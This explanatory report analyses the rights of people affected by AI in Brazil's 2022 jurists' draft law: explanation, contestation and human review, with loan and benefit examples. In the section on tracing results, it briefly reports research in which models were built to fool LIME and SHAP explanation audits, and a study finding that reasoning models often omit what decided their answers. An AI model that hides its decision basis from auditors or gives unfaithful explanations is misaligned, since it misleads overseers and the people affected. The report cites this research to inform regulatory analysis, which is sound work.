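# The rights of people affected by AI in the draft law of Brazil's commission of jurists (2022)

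## The jurists' draft and the data protection law it built on

In 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, asked eighteen legal experts to draft a general law on artificial intelligence. They delivered the draft on 6 December. Its second chapter gives people affected by AI systems six rights: prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation, non-discrimination with correction of bias, and protection of personal data. In 2023 Pacheco introduced the draft as Senate Bill 2338/2023, which senators have since amended heavily.

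Brazil has had a general data protection law, Law 13.709 (LGPD, its Portuguese initials), since 2018. Under that law, people can request a review of a decision made by a computer alone, but they cannot insist that a human do the review. Congress tried to add that right in 2019, but the president vetoed it, and the veto stood by one vote in the Senate. The jurists took up the question again three years later.

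### The commission

Three bills on AI were already before Congress when Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022: Bill 5.051 of 2019, Bill 21 of 2020 and Bill 872 of 2021. The commission had to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text that could replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was rapporteur, the member who assembles and presents the text.

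They held their first formal meeting on 30 March. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva opened by listing ideas on which he saw a basic international consensus, including privacy, transparency and explainability, non-discrimination, and human control of technology. He presented these as principles, and said that one of the hard choices ahead was how far the law should stay at the level of principle. He also warned of the risk of answering questions nobody had yet formulated. By December, several of his principles had become rights that a person can invoke against a company or a public body.

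Danilo Doneda, who had worked on the LGPD, gave a different warning at the same meeting. He thought it risky to see AI regulation as the next step after Brazil's laws on the internet and personal data, because the concepts and tools for regulating AI were much less settled than those for data protection had been when Congress passed the LGPD.

Most of the commission's remaining work was consultation. Cueva summarized it in a speech when the commission handed over its report, printed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission held four days of public hearings in April and May, with twelve panels. One panel covered transparency, review, human intervention and the correction of bias, nearly the same subjects as the second chapter of the eventual draft. A two-day international seminar followed in June, and companies, universities, government bodies,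 civil society groups and individuals sent 102 written contributions.

On 18 May the members split into five subgroups: concepts and principles; rights and governance rules; risk categories and impact assessment; innovation; and supervision. The coordinators were Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente. Each subgroup proposed chapters, and Mendes combined them. The original 120-day deadline proved too short, and in July the commission got 120 more days.

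The members unanimously approved the report on 1 December 2022. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Cueva told them that the text reflected "the consensus or at least the average of the opinions" from the hearings, the seminar and the academic literature. Before closing, he added that there had been a fear of doing too little or too much, and that the result was perhaps an average of all the members' opinions. Mendes stressed the unanimity, which she said nobody had expected, and insisted that the report was a collective work rather than her own.

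"Average" is probably the more careful word, since eighteen jurists can agree on a text without the hundred-odd contributors agreeing on it too. Thiago Sombra, another member, acknowledged when the commission delivered the report that the members had inevitably made choices in the text. It is hard to reconstruct how they reached those choices, because, as Claudia Lima Marques remarked on the same occasion, they had spoken little in the public meetings and done much in the others. So it would be a mistake to treat the six rights as the doctrine of Cueva, Mendes or any one subgroup.

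The members did explain their choice of scope. Juliano Maranhão said on 1 December that they had covered only the relations between the suppliers, operators and users of AI and the people it affects. They left AI's harm to the environment and its effect on employment to other policies.

### Who holds the rights, and against whom

Mendes read out the main definitions and the six rights at that meeting. Apart from a few small words, they match Articles 4 and 5 of the bill that Pacheco filed as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system with some degree of autonomy that infers how to reach a set of objectives, by machine learning or by logic and knowledge representation, and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. Much of the second chapter depends on those three kinds of output, so the law covers a score that only advises a bank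 clerk as well as an automatic refusal.

The duties fall on two kinds of actor. A supplier (*fornecedor*) is a person or organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system or commissions one, to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges money. An operator (*operador*) is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The bill calls both "AI agents", a term that does not refer to software here.

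If a bank scores loan applicants with a program that a specialist firm sells under its own brand, the firm is the supplier and the bank is the operator. If the bank instead commissions a program and runs it as part of its own branded service, the bank is both. Foreign drafts often call the operator a "user". Mendes explained that the commission avoided this term because in Brazil *usuário* suggests the consumer at the end of the chain, who is usually the person in need of protection.

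The jurists' term *operador* can confuse readers because the LGPD already uses it for whoever processes personal data on behalf of the controller, who makes the decisions about the processing. The bank in the example is therefore an operator under the draft but a controller under the LGPD. A cloud company that only stores and processes data on the bank's instructions is an operator under the LGPD but need not be one under the draft.

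The draft gives the rights to "persons affected by AI systems". Article 4 does not define the term, which is a surprising gap in a chapter built around these people. The term most naturally covers anyone an AI system affects, whether or not they use the system or supplied any data to it. Mendes supported this broad reading when she told the commission that it was enough for the person to be affected. The definitions leave courts and regulators to decide how indirect an effect can be and still count.

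Article 5 then gives affected persons six rights, which they exercise in the form and under the conditions that the rest of the chapter sets:

1. Prior information: a person is entitled to know beforehand about their interactions with AI systems.
2. Explanation: a person may ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction that an AI system has made.
3. Contestation: a person may challenge decisions or predictions that produce legal effects or have a significant impact on their interests.
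4. Human participation: a person is entitled to human determination and participation in the decisions of AI systems, with allowance for the context and the state of the art in technology.
5. Non-discrimination: a person is entitled to equal treatment and to the correction of discriminatory bias, whether direct, indirect, illegal or abusive.
6. Privacy and data protection: a person keeps the protection that the relevant legislation, above all the LGPD, already gives to their privacy and personal data.

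Suppliers and operators must tell people, clearly and accessibly, how to exercise these rights. A person can assert them before the administrative authorities or in court, alone or as part of a group.

Articles 9 and 10 limit the rights to contestation and human intervention to outputs that produce relevant legal effects or have a significant impact on the person's interests, a condition this report calls a "significant effect". The wording varies slightly, as Article 5 refers to "legal effects" rather than "relevant legal effects" and mentions decisions and predictions but not recommendations, which Article 9 adds. The draft defines neither "relevant" nor "significant". A refusal of credit or of a social benefit would surely qualify, and a film recommendation surely would not, but many cases fall in between.

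A significant effect is different from high risk, which is a property of the system and depends on its purpose. The bill bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by the state, and lists fourteen purposes that make a system high-risk, including credit rating, hiring, access to essential services, medical uses and the administration of justice. High-risk systems require extra documentation, testing and record-keeping. The six rights, however, apply whatever the system's level of risk, as Mendes said on 1 December.

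The rights to an explanation and a review do not depend on whether a system is on the draft's high-risk list. A program that controls traffic lights is on the list as part of critical infrastructure, yet it may never make a decision about a particular person that they would want to contest. A small trader who loses a livelihood because a program shuts them out of an online marketplace could demand an explanation and a review, even though that program may well fall outside the list. If the jurists had tied the rights to the list, the trader's claim would have depended on whether someone had thought to include marketplaces.

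### What the LGPD already gave

The data protection law defines the person it protects differently. The *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), in the official text published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, protects the data subject (*titular*), the natural person to whom the personal data being processed refer. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person, so people have no claim under the law if no data about them are processed.

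A loan applicant is both an affected person under the draft and a data subject under the LGPD, since a bank that scores an applicant has to process the applicant's data. Someone who lives on a street where the police send extra patrols because a program predicts crime there is also an affected person, but quite possibly not a data subject. The program may hold no data about that resident, only counts of past incidents, and the LGPD does not treat anonymised data as personal data so long as nobody can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. The LGPD would be of little help to the resident anyway, because Article 4 excludes processing exclusively for public security, national defence or criminal investigation. The jurists put criminal investigation and public security on their high-risk list, and people affected by those uses keep the six rights.

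Article 20 of the LGPD is the provision in existing law closest to the draft's second chapter. It allows data subjects to request review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect their interests. These expressly include decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

Article 20 of the data protection law applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If a model proposes a refusal and an employee signs it, the bank can argue that Article 20 does not apply, even if the employee gave the decision little thought. The draft does not use the word "solely". When the commission handed over its report, Bioni described the people the draft was meant to protect as those who face wholly or partly automated decisions every day, from a grant of credit to a cash-transfer programme.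 On another point Article 20 is broader, at least on paper, because a decision need only "affect" the person's interests, while the draft requires a significant impact before anyone can contest a decision.

The LGPD also gives people a limited right to know how automated decisions about them are made. On request, the controller must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision, but it may withhold trade and industrial secrets. If it does, the data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the processing for discriminatory aspects.

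The authority may audit but does not have to, and its audit covers only discrimination. The article does not require it to pass the criteria on to the person who asked. An audit therefore does little for an applicant whose score rests on a plain mistake that involves no discrimination.

### The human reviewer and the veto of 2019

When the LGPD became law in August 2018, Article 20 required a natural person (a human being) to carry out the review. On 27 December 2018 the government removed this requirement through Provisional Measure 869, which allowed another program to do the review. A provisional measure is a decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute.

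When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it restored the human reviewer, this time in a separate paragraph. A natural person would carry out the review under rules from the data protection authority. As a concession, the authority would take into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019, giving his reasons in *Mensagem Nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). He wrote that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He argued that it would also interfere with credit risk analysis and new business models in finance, which would reduce the credit offered to consumers, change its terms, and affect inflation and monetary policy. The central bank and the economy ministry were among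 the bodies that had recommended the veto.

Bolsonaro gave no figures for these claims and did not discuss the concession, which Congress had evidently written with small firms in mind. The paragraph was admittedly ambiguous. It could be read as letting the authority exempt a start-up altogether, or only adjust how the start-up's human review should work. A government worried about start-ups had some reason to dislike the second reading, but the worry about credit concerned banks, which can afford reviewers.

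Congress, which can override a veto, debated this one on 2 October 2019. In the Senado Federal transcript, the two sides disagree mostly about how much work human review would involve. Vinicius Poit, a deputy of the pro-market party Novo, imagined two friends who write a program and soon have a hundred thousand customers. He argued that they could not check everything the computer did, and that humans cannot review some algorithms in any case. Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, asked what it would cost to hire the reviewers and predicted that start-ups would stay out of Brazil.

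Celso Russomanno, a deputy known for consumer causes, replied that they had misunderstood the proposal. He said nobody would have to review a whole database. A consumer who found an error would ask for its correction, and in a start-up the owner could do this personally. Aguinaldo Ribeiro likewise argued that human review would apply only when a citizen believed a company had misused their data.

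Russomanno and Ribeiro were right that review would happen only on request, and not all of Poit's hundred thousand customers would complain. But Russomanno oversimplified by treating every complaint as a typing error. A wrong birth date is quick to fix. Review is much harder when a customer accepts that all the data are correct but objects to the model's conclusion, and Poit's remark that people may be unable to check some algorithms applies to that case.

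The deputies voted 261 to 163 to override the veto. In the Senate, parties changed their positions during the vote. The MDB, which had at first supported the veto, changed its recommendation, and its leader Eduardo Braga said that citizens needed a human to answer for their complaint. Rodrigo Pacheco, then leader of the Democratas in the Senate, withdrew his party's instruction to uphold the veto and left each senator free to decide. The senators voted 40 to 15 to override. But an override needs 257 deputies and 41 senators, as *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) explained that day, so the veto stood by one Senate vote. The article, from the federal government's data-processing company, Serpro, said that when someone asks for the review of an automated decision, another machine may therefore do it.

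Large majorities of those voting in both houses wanted human review, so this outcome was not a considered rejection of it. The LGPD allows a company to use a human reviewer but does not require one. In the worst case, a person refused credit by a program can ask for a review, be refused again by a second program, then ask for the criteria and be told that they are a trade secret. Article 10 of the jurists' draft goes against the veto by letting an affected person ask for human intervention or review where a decision has a significant effect.

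### From draft to bill

Pacheco, by then president of the Senate, filed Bill 2338 in May 2023. That August, the Senate set up a temporary committee at his request to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report, according to the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had also chaired the joint committee on the LGPD measure in 2019. The procedural record in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that the temporary committee approved a rewritten text on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate passed it five days later, with four senators recording their opposition. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The deputies postponed their vote in June 2026, and any changes they make will have to go back to the Senate.

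## Prior information and the right to an explanation

Article 7 of the draft sets out the right to prior information. People should receive a general description of an AI system before anyone uses it on them, without having to ask. Article 8 sets out the right to an explanation of a single output, which people receive afterwards and only on request. The two articles in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, differ from those in the bill that Pacheco filed only in a few small words.

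The rights to prior information and to an explanation apply even when an AI system does not significantly affect the person. Someone could therefore ask a streaming service why it recommended a film, although they could not contest the recommendation. In their introductory note to the draft, the jurists describe information and transparency as basic rights wherever people and machines interact.

### What people should know beforehand

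Article 7 requires clear and adequate information on six subjects, and regulations may add others:

1. the automated nature of the interaction and the decision;
2. a general description of the system, the kinds of output it is meant to produce, and the consequences for the person;
3. the identity of the operators, and the governance measures the organisation has adopted in developing and using the system;
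4. the roles of the system and of the humans involved in reaching an output;
5. the categories of personal data the system uses;
6. measures for security, non-discrimination and reliability, including accuracy, precision and coverage.

The third item mentions operators but not suppliers, so a loan applicant would learn that the bank operates the scoring program but not necessarily which firm built it. The sixth item is harder to satisfy than it looks because the draft does not define accuracy, precision or coverage. A bank's figures for them would also be incomplete, since the bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

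The complete information must be publicly available, on paper or online. For the first item, the fact of automation, people must also be shown easily recognisable icons or symbols where suitable. A separate rule covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. If a shop uses cameras to infer customers' moods or estimate their age, it must tell the people exposed to them that such a system is in use there and how it works.

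Article 7 also requires developers of systems meant for vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities, to design them so that these people can understand how the systems work and what rights they have. One simplified text will rarely be enough. IAB's *Projeto de Lei nº 2.338/2023*, a legal opinion by the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers on the July 2024 version of the bill, points out that blind people and autistic people need different vocabulary, and that telephone chatbots are a problem for deaf people.

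The article's weakest part is its timing, because it requires the information before the "contracting or use" of the system, and a person scored by a bank does neither. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for a coalition of digital rights groups, warned that this wording could exclude such people, along with anyone whose face a camera recognises in a public place. They proposed that people also receive the information whenever they interact with a system or it processes their personal data.

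Their narrow reading is possible, but Article 7 does not specify whose use counts. The bank's own use of the program could be enough, and this reading fits better with a right that belongs to everyone affected. Their amendment would remove the doubt for loan applicants. It would not help the resident of the street with extra police patrols, who does not interact with the crime-prediction program and may not have any data in it.

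Azevedo and her co-authors also warned of "opacity through transparency", where a company supplies so much information that nobody can read it all. A notice that covers six subjects could easily have this problem. Later versions of the bill are much shorter on this point. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes an article that gives people free and accessible information about their interactions with AI systems, including the fact of automation. The article no longer includes the word "prior", which was still in the July 2024 version.

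### What people can ask afterwards

Under Article 8 an affected person can ask about the criteria and procedures behind an output and the main factors that shaped it in their own case. The answer has to cover:

1. the system's rationale and logic, and what the decision means for the person, including its expected consequences;
2. how much the system contributed to the decision;
3. the data processed and their source, the criteria and, "when appropriate", the weight of each, as applied to the person's situation;
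4. how the person can contest the decision;
5. the possibility of asking for human intervention.

The procedure must be free and simple, and use language that lets the person understand the result. The deadline is fifteen days from the request, with one extension of fifteen days allowed in complex cases.

Article 8 does not specify who must answer. The operator is the natural choice because it deals with the affected person, but it may know little about a program it has bought. Article 20 partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems by requiring suppliers and operators to take technical measures to make results explainable, and to give general information about the model's logic to operators and to people the model may affect. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 1 December 2022, Mendes told the commission that these technical measures were only for high-risk systems.

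The right to an explanation has no such limit in the draft. A small online shop could have to explain what its program did even though nobody had a duty to make that program explainable. The draft goes further than Article 8 for public bodies that use high-risk systems. When an output significantly affects a citizen, a competent official, not the software, has to give the explanation in person.

### A refused loan

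Suppose that Ana applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank uses a program that gives each applicant a score. Under Article 7, its notice might read:

> A computer program will give you a score that estimates how likely you are to repay this loan. If you score below 600, we will refuse the loan automatically. If you score 600 or more, an employee will decide. The program uses data on your income, debts, past payments, job and time as our customer. It cannot score people without a credit history, so an employee decides those applications. This bank operates the program, and our risk committee approves every change to it. We encrypt your data and test the program twice a year for errors and for unfair differences between groups. In the last test, its predictions were correct for 88 of every 100 borrowers. Of those it predicted would default, 60 in 100 did.

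Ana scores 540 and the bank refuses. She asks why, and within fifteen days she receives a letter:

> The program gave you 540 points. We automatically refuse applications that score below 600, so no employee took part in the decision. Every applicant starts with 650 points. You lost 70 because your repayments would take 38% of your income, 60 because of two late payments on a phone bill, and 20 because you opened your account only five months ago. You gained 40 because you have had the same job for four years. Your income and job come from your application, the late payments from a credit bureau, and the age of your account from our records. You will not receive this loan, but you may apply again at any time. You can contest the decision through our website or at any branch, and you can ask for an employee to review it.

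Ana can act on the letter. If the phone company reported the late payments by mistake, correcting the record would bring her score to exactly 600 points, and an employee would then consider her application.

Article 20 of the LGPD already lets her ask for the criteria and procedures behind the refusal. The bank could try to comply by replying that a statistical model weighs income, debts, payment history, employment and time as a customer, and that it refuses applicants below a fixed score. Article 19 lets her obtain, within fifteen days, a full statement of the data the bank holds on her, where they came from and the criteria used. From both answers she could learn about the late payments and the credit bureau, but not that the late payments had lowered her score by 60 points, or that she would have reached the threshold without them.

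The draft's main addition for Ana is therefore an explanation of how her data affected her result. A court that reads the LGPD generously might find that it requires this too, since Article 20 refers to the criteria "used for" the decision, but under that law the bank can respond that the details are a trade secret. The draft also leaves the bank some discretion, because the bank must disclose the weights only "when appropriate". It could name the late payments as one of the main factors without giving the points.

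### When nobody can trace the result

Ana's letter is easy to write because her bank uses a scorecard, which adds and subtracts fixed points, so the calculation is the explanation. Many newer models combine hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network, where the effect of a late payment depends on the rest of the application. At the commission's public hearings, Mariane Schettert repeated another speaker's point that AI cannot explain the rationale of its answers. If she is right, Article 8 requires explanations that some operators cannot give.

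Operators of such models usually use a second program to estimate the reasons for a score. A common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that holds only for applicants like this one. Another, SHAP, adds the applicant's details to the calculation one at a time, in different orders, and averages the effect of each. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so they look much like Ana's points.

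Such figures can be badly wrong about the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided solely on a protected characteristic, such as the race of criminal defendants or the gender of German borrowers. They trained each model to recognise the artificial cases that the explanation methods produce, and to judge those cases by a harmless feature instead. The explanations then often gave the harmless feature as the main reason, although the model had ignored it in every real case. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A bank would only do this if it intended to deceive people, but a regulator still cannot accept a chart from one of these tools as proof of how a bank decides.

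A language model can write its own explanation, which reads better but may be no more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may score differently, but the test shows that an explanation can be fluent and relevant while leaving out what decided the answer.

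The draft has no exception for models that nobody can explain. Article 10 excuses an operator from human review if it proves that review is impossible, but Article 8 has no similar provision. On a strict reading, a bank that cannot explain a model's refusals may not use the model to refuse people. That would push banks towards scorecards and other simple models, which might be less accurate. A lenient reading would let the bank give whatever it knows about the data, the criteria and the model's general logic. Ana would then be in about the same position as she is now under the LGPD.

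A better option than either, at least for credit, is for the bank to run Ana's application again without the late payments and report the new score. This accurately shows what the model does with the late payments, which is the fact Ana most needs, though it does not reveal how the model works inside. The method works less well when several details matter only in combination, because the bank then has to choose which of them to change.

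Azevedo and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a system is lawful without knowing exactly how it reached a result, for example by checking whether any groups are missing from its training data. They are right, and the point matters for discrimination. It responds to the claim that opaque systems are beyond the reach of the law, but such a check does not give a refused applicant the reasons for the decision. The draft law treats opacity as a danger in itself, since low explainability is one of the grounds on which the regulator may add a system to the high-risk list.

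### Credit scores and trade secrets

Brazilians had a right to some of this information before the LGPD. Law 12.414 of 2011 regulates the positive credit register, which records the bills people pay on time as well as those they do not. It gives people on the register the right to know the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis, subject to business secrecy. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice, the court on which Cueva sits, held that credit scoring was lawful and did not need the consumer's consent. The court summarised its position the following year in Súmula 550, a short statement of settled case law, under which consumers may ask for clarification about the personal information that went into a score and the sources of the data.

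The court let companies keep their formulas and statistical models secret, so consumers could learn what information a company held about them but not how it used that information to calculate a score. Article 8 of the draft goes further by including the criteria and, when appropriate, their weights in the explanation. The article does not mention trade secrets.

Article 20(V) requires suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to give people, on request, adequate information for interpreting the results in their case, while respecting industrial and commercial secrecy. Credit rating is on the high-risk list, so Ana could rely on both articles for almost the same information, but only Article 20(V) makes an exception for trade secrets.

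The more natural reading is that the jurists left Article 20's exception out of Article 8 on purpose. Article 20 applies only to high-risk systems, so if its exception also limited Article 8, people refused a loan would have a weaker right to an explanation than people who asked about a film recommendation. The jurists also protected trade secrets expressly when they required companies to publish the conclusions of their impact assessments, where competitors could read them. A bank would still argue that the exception is pointless unless it covers both articles, and a sentence in Article 8 settling the question would have been safer.

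The commercial objection to disclosure is serious. A scoring firm sells its choice of criteria and weights, and a competitor who collected enough letters like Ana's could work out most of the scorecard. Applicants could also learn to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Samanta Oliveira, another speaker at the hearings, argued that developers of low-risk AI should have no further liability once they had made it clearly understandable, with their trade secrets respected.

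Azevedo and colleagues note that many people see talk of "black boxes" as an excuse for guarding commercial secrets. They want the state to be able to audit AI systems regardless of industrial secrets, with penalties for officials who misuse what they see. IAB, which worries about patents and know-how, asks the authority to keep its checks of an algorithm confidential. The two positions are compatible, because a company can let an auditor examine its model without revealing it to rivals.

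An audit still gives Ana no reasons, so the dispute is about how much her letter must contain. She does not need the formula. The bank could list the main factors in order and tell her that she would have reached 600 without the late payments. This would reveal much less of the scorecard than printing the points, and the words "when appropriate" allow it.

Senators later resolved the doubt about the text in favour of secrecy. The version that Data Privacy Brasil quotes gives the right to an explanation only for high-risk systems. The explanation must respect commercial and industrial secrecy while including "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information. Regulations are to fill in the details. The organisation, which has Bioni among its directors, proposed several changes to the article but none to the sentence on secrecy. A regulator could use the word "sufficient" to require something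 like Ana's letter, or could accept much less.

Industry's published case for the narrower right is based more on cost than on trade secrets. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide for companies from the Minas Gerais federation of industries (FIEMG), justifies the limit by the cost and complexity of human review. That is a weak reason to restrict explanations, since software can draft most of them.

The closest European provision, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, is also narrower than the jurists' Article 8. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.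 Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require the organisation to name its data sources.

Like Article 8, it does not mention trade secrets, but the EU's Court of Justice has dealt with them under European data protection law. In February 2025 the court decided the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that giving her a complex formula would not count as an explanation, and that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The jurists' draft has no such procedure for Article 8.

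## Contesting a decision and asking for human intervention

Ana now knows why the bank refused her loan. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, Article 9 of the draft lets her challenge it and have it reviewed. Article 10 lets her ask for a human to intervene or carry out the review. Article 11 requires a human to take a meaningful part in the process and make the final decision, even if nobody requests it, where harm may be irreversible or hard to reverse, or where a decision could endanger someone's life or physical safety.

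In the wording that Pacheco filed, Article 9 does not specify who does the review. The bank could therefore have a second program review Ana's challenge unless she also relies on Article 10. She can make both requests in one letter. Neither article sets a deadline for the answer, which is odd because Article 8 allows fifteen days for an explanation.

### What people can contest

Articles 9 and 10 apply only to outputs with a significant effect. Cutting off a state benefit plainly has a legal effect, because it ends a legal entitlement. Nobody is entitled to a loan, so Ana would do better to argue that the refusal had a significant impact on her interests. A prediction can qualify too, but probably only once someone acts on it, since an unread fraud score has not yet changed anything for the person.

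In *Parecer*, his June report to the Senate's temporary committee, Gomes (2024) later defined "relevant legal effects" as negative legal consequences of a modifying, preventing or extinguishing kind that affect fundamental rights and freedoms. A refused loan would rarely meet that definition.

Suppose Rosa receives a monthly family benefit. The agency that pays it uses a program to compare public records and estimate each household's income. The program recommends cutting Rosa's benefit, and a clerk signs the decision.

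The LGPD allows review only of "solely" automated decisions, so the clerk's signature could defeat Rosa's request. She would have to show how little the clerk did, in an office she has never seen. Article 9 of the draft covers recommendations as well as decisions, so she would not need to make that argument. The agency might still object that the recommendation had no legal effect until the clerk signed. But a recommendation never takes effect by itself, so on that reading, including recommendations in the article would add almost nothing.

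The easiest case for Rosa is a factual error. If the program counted wages from a job she left a year ago, Article 9 lets her have the outdated data corrected, as the LGPD already does. The draft adds more when the data are correct and the conclusion is wrong. It lets people contest outputs that rest on discriminatory or unreasonable inferences, or on inferences contrary to good faith, and it describes three kinds:

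1. Inferences from data that are unsuitable or abusive for the purpose. The agency might have judged Rosa's income from holiday photographs on her sister's social media page.
2. Inferences from imprecise or statistically unreliable methods. The program might flag far more honest households than dishonest ones.
3. Inferences that do not properly consider the individual. The program might have given Rosa the average income of a street vendor, although she works only two days a week because she looks after a disabled son.

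An unreliable method can look accurate. Imagine that 200 of 10,000 households have undeclared income. The program finds 180 of them but also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest households. It classifies about 95% of households correctly, yet 73% of those it flags have done nothing wrong. Rosa would need the second figure, and an agency that published only the first would be hiding the problem. Article 7 helps her because it requires information on precision as well as accuracy.

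The rule on individuality is harder to apply. Every statistical prediction treats a person as a member of some group, so under a literal reading, people could contest any such prediction. The word "adequately" in the article allows a narrower reading, under which the objection succeeds if the program did not use a relevant fact, such as Rosa's working hours, that the agency had or could easily have obtained.

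It is also unclear whether people can contest these inferences when the effect on them is small. Under the paragraph, people can "also" contest outputs based on such inferences, which could mean that no significant effect is required. More likely, it only describes what a person may object to, since it would be strange to create a separate right to contest trivial outputs through the word "also" alone.

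### When a person must do the review

Article 10 reverses the result of the 2019 veto for outputs with a significant effect, including effects from profiling. Rosa's position is stronger still because systems that assess eligibility for state benefits are high-risk, and Article 21 requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to give citizens easy and effective access to human review by the competent official.

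Under Article 10, the operator can refuse human review only if it is "proven to be impossible". This test is demanding, because review can be slow, expensive and unpopular with start-ups but still possible. A company might meet the test if it has deleted the records behind a decision, or if nobody can assess its model. In the second case, operators could benefit from choosing opaque models.

An operator that relies on the exception must provide an effective alternative that re-examines the decision, takes the person's arguments into account and repairs any damage. Another program may carry out the re-examination, but it cannot just run the same data through the same model, because that would ignore the person's arguments. Even under the exception, people therefore get more than the LGPD guarantees them. Article 21 has no such exception for public bodies, so Rosa's agency could not easily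 use the exception against her.

### Ambulances and the final human decision

Article 11 is the strictest of the three articles and the least developed. It might even cover the decision to cut Rosa's benefit. A court could find the harm hard to reverse, because the agency can pay the arrears later but cannot undo an eviction. A human would then have to take a meaningful part in the decision before the cut, and a clerk signing without opening the file would not meet that requirement.

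Emergency dispatch is a harder case. The draft lists programs that send or prioritise ambulances and fire engines as high-risk, and lives depend on their outputs. If a call arrives every ten seconds during a storm and one dispatcher needs twenty seconds to approve each of the program's proposals, the thirtieth caller waits about five minutes for approval. Unlike Article 10, Article 11 has no exception for this situation.

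A sensible service would let the program send an ambulance at once and let the dispatcher recall or redirect it. Only a human could refuse a call or move it down the queue. This works while enough ambulances are available, because an unnecessary trip does little harm. It fails when two patients need the last ambulance, because sending it to one withholds it from the other. The service could then let the program's choice stand unless the dispatcher changes it within a few seconds, but it is hard to call that a final human decision.

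The jurists probably did not intend the strictest reading, since their high-risk list includes autonomous vehicles that can endanger people, and a passenger cannot approve each use of the brakes. But nothing in the article lets a dispatcher set the policy in advance and leave individual cases to the program. A short exception for emergencies, with human review immediately afterwards, would have solved the problem.

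### Whether the reviewer only ratifies the machine

All of this assumes that humans correct a program's mistakes, but they may instead defer to it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to take court systems off the high-risk list if a human supervised them. Gomes rejected it in *Complementação de Voto*, a 28 November 2024 supplement to his report, arguing that human supervision does not necessarily reduce the risk because operators may trust the results too much.

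In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans with the help of a supposed AI system. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists saw forty more, twelve of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

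These were specialists doing their own job, so a benefits clerk with a long queue might well do worse. Evidence from public administration is less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow advice presented as coming from an algorithm more than similar advice presented as coming from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because an official who trusts a program no more than an expert may still fail to check either.

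Article 20 of the draft requires the people who supervise a high-risk system to understand its limits, interpret its results correctly and know about the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result, or stop the system. The power to reverse a result is essential, since a clerk who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the program will seldom disagree. Knowing about the tendency to over-rely is a weaker remedy, because wrong suggestions misled even radiologists with years of training in reading scans.

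People who request a review can also tell the reviewer what to check, an advantage that the experiment could not capture. Rosa writes that she left the job and says where to find the proof, whereas nobody told the radiologists which suggestions to doubt. Human review is therefore likely to work better when someone contests a result than when a clerk approves hundreds of results a day. The draft could have strengthened this review by requiring a reviewer other than the clerk who signed. An agency could also add files with known errors to its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Article 20 requires automatic records of how a high-risk system operates, but it requires neither of these safeguards.

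### The Senate's limit to high-risk systems

Under the draft, the rights in Articles 8 to 11 do not depend on the system's level of risk. In 2024, the Senate limited explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems in Article 6 of its text (quoted by Data Privacy Brasil from the version before the Chamber in September 2025). The last version that Gomes put to the committee, in December 2024, contains the provisions on oversight (Gomes, second *Complementação de Voto*).

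| Right or duty | Jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Article 8: any AI system | Article 6(I): high-risk systems only |
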